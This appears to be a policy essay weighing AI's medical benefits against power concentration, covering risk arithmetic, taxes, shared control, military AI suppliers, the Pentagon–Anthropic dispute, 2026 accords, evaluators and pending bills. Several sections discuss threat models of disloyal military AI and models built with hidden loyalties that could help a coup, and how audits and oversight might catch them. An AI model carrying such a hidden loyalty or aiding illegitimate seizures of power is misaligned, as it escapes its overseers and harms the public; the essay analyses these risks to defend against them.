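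If AI only makes people richer, giving more weight to the future lowers the risk Jones would tolerate, to less than 1 per cent when γ is 3. But if AI also halves the death rate, the tolerable risk rises above 90 per cent, because future people would live longer too. That result adds up everyone's well-being and assumes that longer lives also mean a larger population, so it would not persuade someone who saw no value in a larger population.

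The models also treat a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 per cent of people, because each person's chance of dying is 10 per cent either way. Jones points out that many people would disagree. The same reasoning produces a disturbing version of Bostrom's threshold. Killing 97 per cent of humanity so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. Bostrom replies that deliberately killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing a risky technology is not. That is a good reply, but it relies on a moral rule that counting life-years leaves out. People who object to anyone being governed without consent appeal to the same kind of rule.

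In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects mainly that Bostrom does not address consent, an omission he calls "shockingly elitist". He thinks the average person would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000. Requiring everyone on earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

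Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, since nobody controls the timing of AI and attempts to change it could backfire. This answers the charge that he is telling governments to rush, but it leaves open who has the right to take the risk. If a company launched superintelligence based on its own estimate that doing so would raise life expectancy, it would have made the most important decision in history for everyone else, even if everything went well afterwards.

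Some people may also not want to live that long. Bostrom considers the view that a life is complete at about 70, which would justify much longer delays. He thinks people who hold this view confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now often come with it. In a study he cites, researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The study is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but it doesn't show that they would risk everyone else's life to do so.

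### Who would get the treatment?

Bostrom's formula assumes everyone gets the longer life, but in practice companies or governments would control access to it. Suppose only one person in ten gets the treatment and has 1,400 years left, while everyone else still has 40. Average life expectancy after a successful launch is then 176 years, and the tolerable risk of extinction is still 77 per cent. But nine people in ten gain nothing, so any risk of extinction leaves them worse off. The average doesn't show this because the few very long lives raise it so much.

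Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay, because the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a later one. This is a serious point against comfortable, healthy people who recommend patience, but it assumes that the worst off would get the treatment. His paper leaves out most questions about how countries and individuals would share the gains.

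Amodei is hopeful because societies usually adopt new medicines once they exist. But that record comes from a world in which governments needed healthy workers and voters could punish a health minister. Rulers who needed neither workers nor voters might still treat everyone, since a drug that costs a few dollars to make is a cheap way to be popular. They could also make treatment depend on obedience, and a patient who needed a yearly dose from a government nobody could remove would have good reason never to criticise it.

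### Does medicine need general AI?

If narrower systems could produce most of the medical benefit, people would not have to choose between cures and agency. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize, but it can't run a ministry or command an army. A government could fund many tools like it without making any officials unnecessary.

Amodei thinks such tools would not be enough. He describes AlphaFold as a narrow tool in a narrow domain and expects the large gains to come from AI that does everything biologists do, from inventing methods to directing experiments. Microsoft's diagnosis study offers some support. IT之家 reports that much of the improvement came from better general models, and that Microsoft's own software then increased the gains. The best results came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI did not build specifically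 for medicine.

On the other hand, those models already exist, and their release did not put a few people in charge of the future. Using them in every hospital would not require more powerful ones. Specialised systems may also improve. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* describes a leading-edge healthcare model that the company is building with the Mayo Clinic. It is uncertain whether this model will beat the best general ones.

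How much medicine would lose by relying on narrower AI depends largely on how long trials take. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. A narrow tool that makes discovery four times as fast cuts the total from 12 years to 9. A superintelligence that makes discovery a hundred times as fast cuts it to about 8, so patients get the drug only about a year earlier than with the narrow tool. If the superintelligence also designed a drug so effective that testing took one year, the total would fall to about one year. These figures are invented, but they show that Amodei's case for general AI depends more on designing much better drugs than on discovering drugs faster.

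An AI labelled as narrow could still be dangerous. One that could do everything a biologist does could probably do much of the work of a chemist, a programmer or an AI researcher, and its owner could move it to other work. Specialised biology systems could also help people make weapons. Much of the threat to agency comes from where people use AI and who controls it, so a general model confined to hospitals and laboratories might be less dangerous than a weaker one that commanded the police.

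Medical progress before superintelligence would also make it easier to wait. Bostrom notes that if death rates from ageing were about to fall by 90 per cent without AGI, fewer lives would be lost during fifty more years of safety work than during ten years of waiting at today's rates. In his formula, with a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 5 per cent a year, the best delay is about 9 years at today's overall death rate and about 53 years at a tenth of that rate. The risk at launch would be about 32 per cent after the shorter delay and about 3 per cent after the longer one.

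He doubts that this will happen soon, because new treatments need trials and then take years to reach most of the world. If he is right, people who are old or seriously ill now could still die because of a long delay. But even modest treatments for ageing would give everyone else more time to wait for safer AI and to settle who controls it.

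## Whether the benefits can be had while decisions stay shared

The argument that a few people will decide the future depends on all of its premises, so a remedy only has to make one of them false. But someone has to agree to each remedy, often the people whose power it would limit, and some remedies could give power to someone new instead of spreading it.

### Sharing the income from AI

Trammell and Patel, who expect the owners of AI to end up with nearly everything, favour a tax on capital. Irwin and colleagues compare several versions. They rate corporation tax as easy to audit but likely to discourage innovation, taxes on wealth and capital gains as middling on both, and a levy on layoffs caused by automation as hard to audit, presumably because a firm can claim it would have cut the jobs anyway.

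They prefer a surcharge on tokens, the small chunks of text that AI companies count to measure use. At 10 per cent, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The cloud company that runs the model would check the AI company's count from outside. If that failed, it would apply an average rate for that kind of model, and as a last resort it would inspect the AI company's systems.

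Google both builds models and runs data centres, so it would often be checking itself. The tax would also fall only on final customers, so a law firm that replaced its clerks with AI would not pay it. The tax would therefore raise money but do little to keep clerks in work. Irwin and colleagues also acknowledge that countries with leading AI companies might veto it.

Any large tax on AI could also weaken citizens politically, because a government that relied on it for revenue would depend more on AI companies than on workers. A law that paid the money directly to residents might help, since people notice a missing payment sooner than a shrinking school budget, though a government that could ignore elections could also repeal the law.

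Governments could instead buy part of the AI companies. Suppose a public fund bought a tenth of companies worth $20 trillion and divided the stake equally among eight billion people. Each person would own $250 of shares, which would pay $12.50 a year at a 5 per cent return. If the companies became a thousand times as valuable, the same shares would pay $12,500 a year. The stake would work like insurance, worth little if AI falls short of expectations and a lot if it takes over the economy, but governments would have to buy it before the price rises. Whoever runs the fund would also vote its shares, so a fund large enough to restrain the companies would make its managers, or the ministers who appoint them, very powerful.

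In 2025, Nick Bostrom proposed an open global investment model, in which private companies would develop AGI under government rules and investors from any country could buy shares. Foreigners who owned part of the leading company would have less reason to race against it, and the model could use existing stock markets and company law. But people need savings to buy shares, so opening the sale to everyone wouldn't do much to spread ownership. A government could also seize the company's data centres on its territory, regardless of how many foreigners owned shares.

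People might keep some leverage by withholding what AI companies still need from them. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that journalists, researchers and artists negotiate as groups over the use of their work. Anyone can copy information almost for free, so a writer who bargains alone gets little, and most of the value goes to whoever can process information at scale. A coalition could demand payment, reports on how a company uses the work, and limits on that use. Competition authorities would have to allow this bargaining, because rivals who set terms together may break antitrust law.

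This proposal directly challenges the premise that nobody will need ordinary people. However, it depends on AI companies continuing to want new human work. Writers can't withhold articles that a model has already learned from, and a system that learned mainly from its own experiments could do without writers.

### Sharing control of the models

Open-weight models are the simplest way to give more people control of AI, but Vincent and colleagues doubt they would be enough. The best closed models may stay ahead, and using an open model profitably may take capital that most people don't have.

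Wide access also helps people who want to do harm. Suppose one person in ten million would use a model to build a weapon. Releasing it to 100 million people would give it to about ten such people. Giving it to 1,000 courts, parliaments, universities and rival companies, with 50 users each, would have about a 1 in 200 chance of reaching one. The smaller group could still use the model to act as a check on the developer. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups similarly recommends that developers share capabilities with several independent groups. But somebody has to choose the institutions, and a government could exclude its opponents.

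An opposition party needs AI that can analyse a budget or find a flaw in an emergency law, but it doesn't need help designing a virus. If developers can reliably separate these abilities, they can give wide access to the useful ones with little loss of safety. This is harder in cybersecurity, because finding a weakness in a computer system helps both defenders and attackers.

Forethought also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers. Suppose an army uses five suppliers, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of providing a disloyal system. If a coup needed disloyal systems from three suppliers, the chance that plotters had enough would be about 0.9 per cent. If it needed only one, the chance would be about 41 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if the army had a single supplier. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when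 the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. Having several suppliers therefore helps only if the loyal systems would stop the disloyal ones. For the same reason, Forethought wants a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

Developers can also train models to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude calls for this refusal "even if the request comes from Anthropic", and compares it to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude is supposed to consider whether people are gaining power through a fair process such as an election, whether courts and the press can still check them, and whether they are acting openly. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec rules out using the company's models for mass surveillance or for "eroding participation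 in civic processes".

Such refusals could restore some of the protection that human soldiers and officials provide, because a plotter would again need help that might be refused. But the developer can rewrite the document or train a version without the rule. Forethought therefore wants research models to refuse to build in secret loyalties, and security strong enough to keep even senior executives from accessing a model that lacks its safeguards. It accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections but still expects them to help, partly because some leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity.

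The rule could also backfire in a disputed election. If two candidates claimed to be president and the army's AI obeyed only one, the people who wrote its definition of legitimacy might have chosen the winner. A simpler rule, that AI must obey the law, leaves its writers less discretion but offers little protection against a ruler who controls the legislature.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

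In 2026 Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute "a warning shot" about how AI could concentrate power.

The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the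 case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

Governments and AI suppliers both have reasonable fears. A supplier that could change an army's AI after delivery could disable it during a war or give it a hidden loyalty. But if no supplier can set limits, nothing in the technology stops a government from watching all its citizens. Letting companies refuse means unelected executives decide what an elected government may do, but it also preserves an obstacle to a government that might one day want to misuse AI.

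Buying from several AI suppliers protects an army if one proves disloyal, but it also makes it easier for a government to find one that will help with mass surveillance. If each of five companies had a 60 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all five refused would be only about 8 per cent.

Congress could reduce the problem by writing the limits into law, which would bind the Pentagon and every supplier. It could also require several parties to approve any change to a military model. Suppose the supplier, the Pentagon and an inspector who answers to Congress must all agree, and each has a 10 per cent chance of approving a corrupt change. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three would approve it is 0.1 per cent. But if each would approve a useful repair 95 per cent of the time, the rule would block about one useful repair in seven.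 A general in a war might find that intolerable, so the Pentagon would probably accept such a rule only in peacetime.

### What governments and companies had done by December 2026

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that each company should monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and make sure they don't break into computer systems. An internal team, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the company's board should check this work. The accord creates no new legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

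*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed to in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

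The accord is mainly about accidents and misuse. An auditor would fulfill the accord's purpose by confirming that a model reliably did what the company wanted, even if the chief executive wanted something terrible. The board committee might restrain an executive, but not a founder with enough votes to replace the board.

Some outside evaluators already work inside the companies. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

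These evaluators are more directly relevant to concentrated power, because they can tell the public that a company is pulling ahead. They might also find a hidden loyalty if the company let them look for one. But they can't stop a release or make anyone pay attention, and the companies they assess could end the arrangement.

Three bills pending in Congress would give the government more authority over AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

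| Measure | How it deals with accidents and misuse | Effect on concentrated power |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Internal controls, auditors and board committees | Small, because companies police themselves |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders study models and research from the inside | Moderate, because they can reveal a growing lead |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations verify models, with no binding federal safety standards | Some transparency, but a government could misuse the power to block |
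| MONITOR Act | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model | Restrains companies but strengthens the officials who grant approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators test models inside companies, and developers are liable for unintended actions that affect third parties | Could slow a runaway lead, but also strengthens officials |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards preventing a few people from controlling the AI. It would let the government's AI testing centre limit how fast companies' capabilities grow and require human oversight of their work. Hashim and colleagues think this could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Human researchers would then still be there to notice an executive building a hidden loyalty into the AI, and rivals would have more time to catch up. But most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. At METR's estimate of Anthropic's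 recent pace, that delay would allow about as much progress as three years did before.

The power to block a model is useful against a reckless company, but a president could also use it to punish a critic or protect a friendly firm. It would be more dangerous if officials kept using a model they had forbidden everyone else to have. The government already has a voluntary process for reviewing frontier AI under an executive order of 2 June. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) describes it as a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access, and asks Trump to publish the framework. Early access may help officials find dangers, but if the terms stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials use it for anything else.

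Congress could limit these dangers by requiring officials to publish their reasons, letting courts review them quickly and making every ban expire unless a judge renews it. None of the three bills overrides stronger state laws, which also helps. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act, proposed in July, wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. A patchwork is a nuisance for companies, but it keeps a captured federal regulator from lifting every rule at once.

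Companies also try to write the rules themselves. Anthropic circulated a draft bill to lawmakers, and it leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Legislators need technical advice, and much of the expertise is inside the companies. This is another reason for legislators to employ their own evaluators.

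### Making decisions expire

Even if nobody can stop power from narrowing for a while, it matters whether the result can be undone. *How to Make the Future Better*, a Forethought essay by MacAskill, proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued to James Madison that every law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living.

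Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, shows that temporary terms can work. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones five years later, and brought these into force four years after that. Forethought reports that the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. A shared AGI project might attract hesitant governments in the same way. But a member that had gained a large lead by the time of renewal could demand far better terms, or leave.

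Expiry dates suit laws that grant power better than laws that limit it. Suppose a law against mass surveillance comes up for renewal every 20 years and has a 95 per cent chance of being renewed each time. Its chance of surviving ten such decisions is only about 60 per cent. It would be safer to make a regulator's emergency powers expire and leave citizens' protections in place.

Twenty years might also be far too long if AI compressed a century of change into a decade. MacAskill suggests instead measuring a law's life by the amount of computation the world does. If yearly computation doubled each year, a law set to last for 20 times this year's total would expire during its fifth year. The law would expire sooner if AI developed faster, as long as someone could measure the computation honestly.

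Space needs rules early, because a country that got there first might turn a brief lead into a permanent one. The sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. MacAskill proposes restrictions that might start only when an intelligence explosion begins, or when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. A new treaty could also require international agreement for claims outside the solar system. The governments that can reach space would have to accept these rules, but the United States is currently very permissive about private companies extracting resources there.

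Governments may find it easiest to agree on a treaty while few of them think the subject matters. A treaty written before anyone can mine an asteroid at scale takes nothing from them yet, and today's patients would lose almost nothing if settling other stars had to wait. Enforcement is the hard part, because a weak treaty would hold back only the countries that obeyed it, and a body strong enough to stop every unauthorised launch could become the singleton that the treaty was meant to prevent.

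### Viatopia and the price of slowing down

Expiring laws, limits on space claims, and MacAskill's short, renewable pauses in AI development would all help to keep many good futures within reach, which is the point of his viatopia. But a commenter on MacAskill's post points out that people who want fast progress may oppose even a month's pause if its supporters openly hope it will lead to a much longer one. The commenter doesn't think supporters should hide this hope, so they would have to win the argument for each extension.

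OpenAI has also proposed limits. In its post *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that competition helps prevent power from concentrating, but that people should also limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to them. In a commentary on the post, Downes (2026) quotes their proposal for "evolving limits" and for safeguards at each new level of capability, and considers it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is right that a limit that can always move may restrain nobody. A firm limit on the most capable systems could spread control by letting slower developers catch up, but safeguards that only the richest companies could afford would concentrate it.

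Countries would find it hard to slow AI development together, because each might gain by secretly going faster. MacAskill thinks China and the United States could still cooperate, since leaders who are already powerful have little reason to gamble on a new world order and spies would probably discover any cheating. Each country could then respond to a violation by speeding up too. This threat works only if the other side discovers the cheating in time, so it would fail if a few months of secret progress were enough to win permanently.

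MacAskill adds that a guaranteed 80 per cent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 per cent chance of all of it. The average share is the same either way, so a government that wanted only as much as possible would have no reason to prefer the guarantee. But a government that would be satisfied with a fifth less and horrified to end up with nothing should prefer it. Sharing could also avoid a war that would shrink the pie.

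Governments could slow the development of AI without slowing every use of it. They could require safety tests for AI that does AI research, or limit the number of new chips and power stations, while hospitals kept using the models they already had. Suppose existing AI makes medical research three times as fast as it would be without AI, and the next generation would make it five times as fast. A one-year pause before that generation would then delay later treatments by about five months. If hospitals and laboratories also had to stop using existing AI for that year, the delay would be nearly ten months.

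The same pause would delay treatments longer if the next generation of AI were much better at medicine: by about eleven months if it made research 50 times as fast, even with existing AI in use. A pause therefore needs a specific purpose, such as finishing an audit for hidden loyalties or passing a law on military AI, and a date on which people decide whether it has achieved that purpose.
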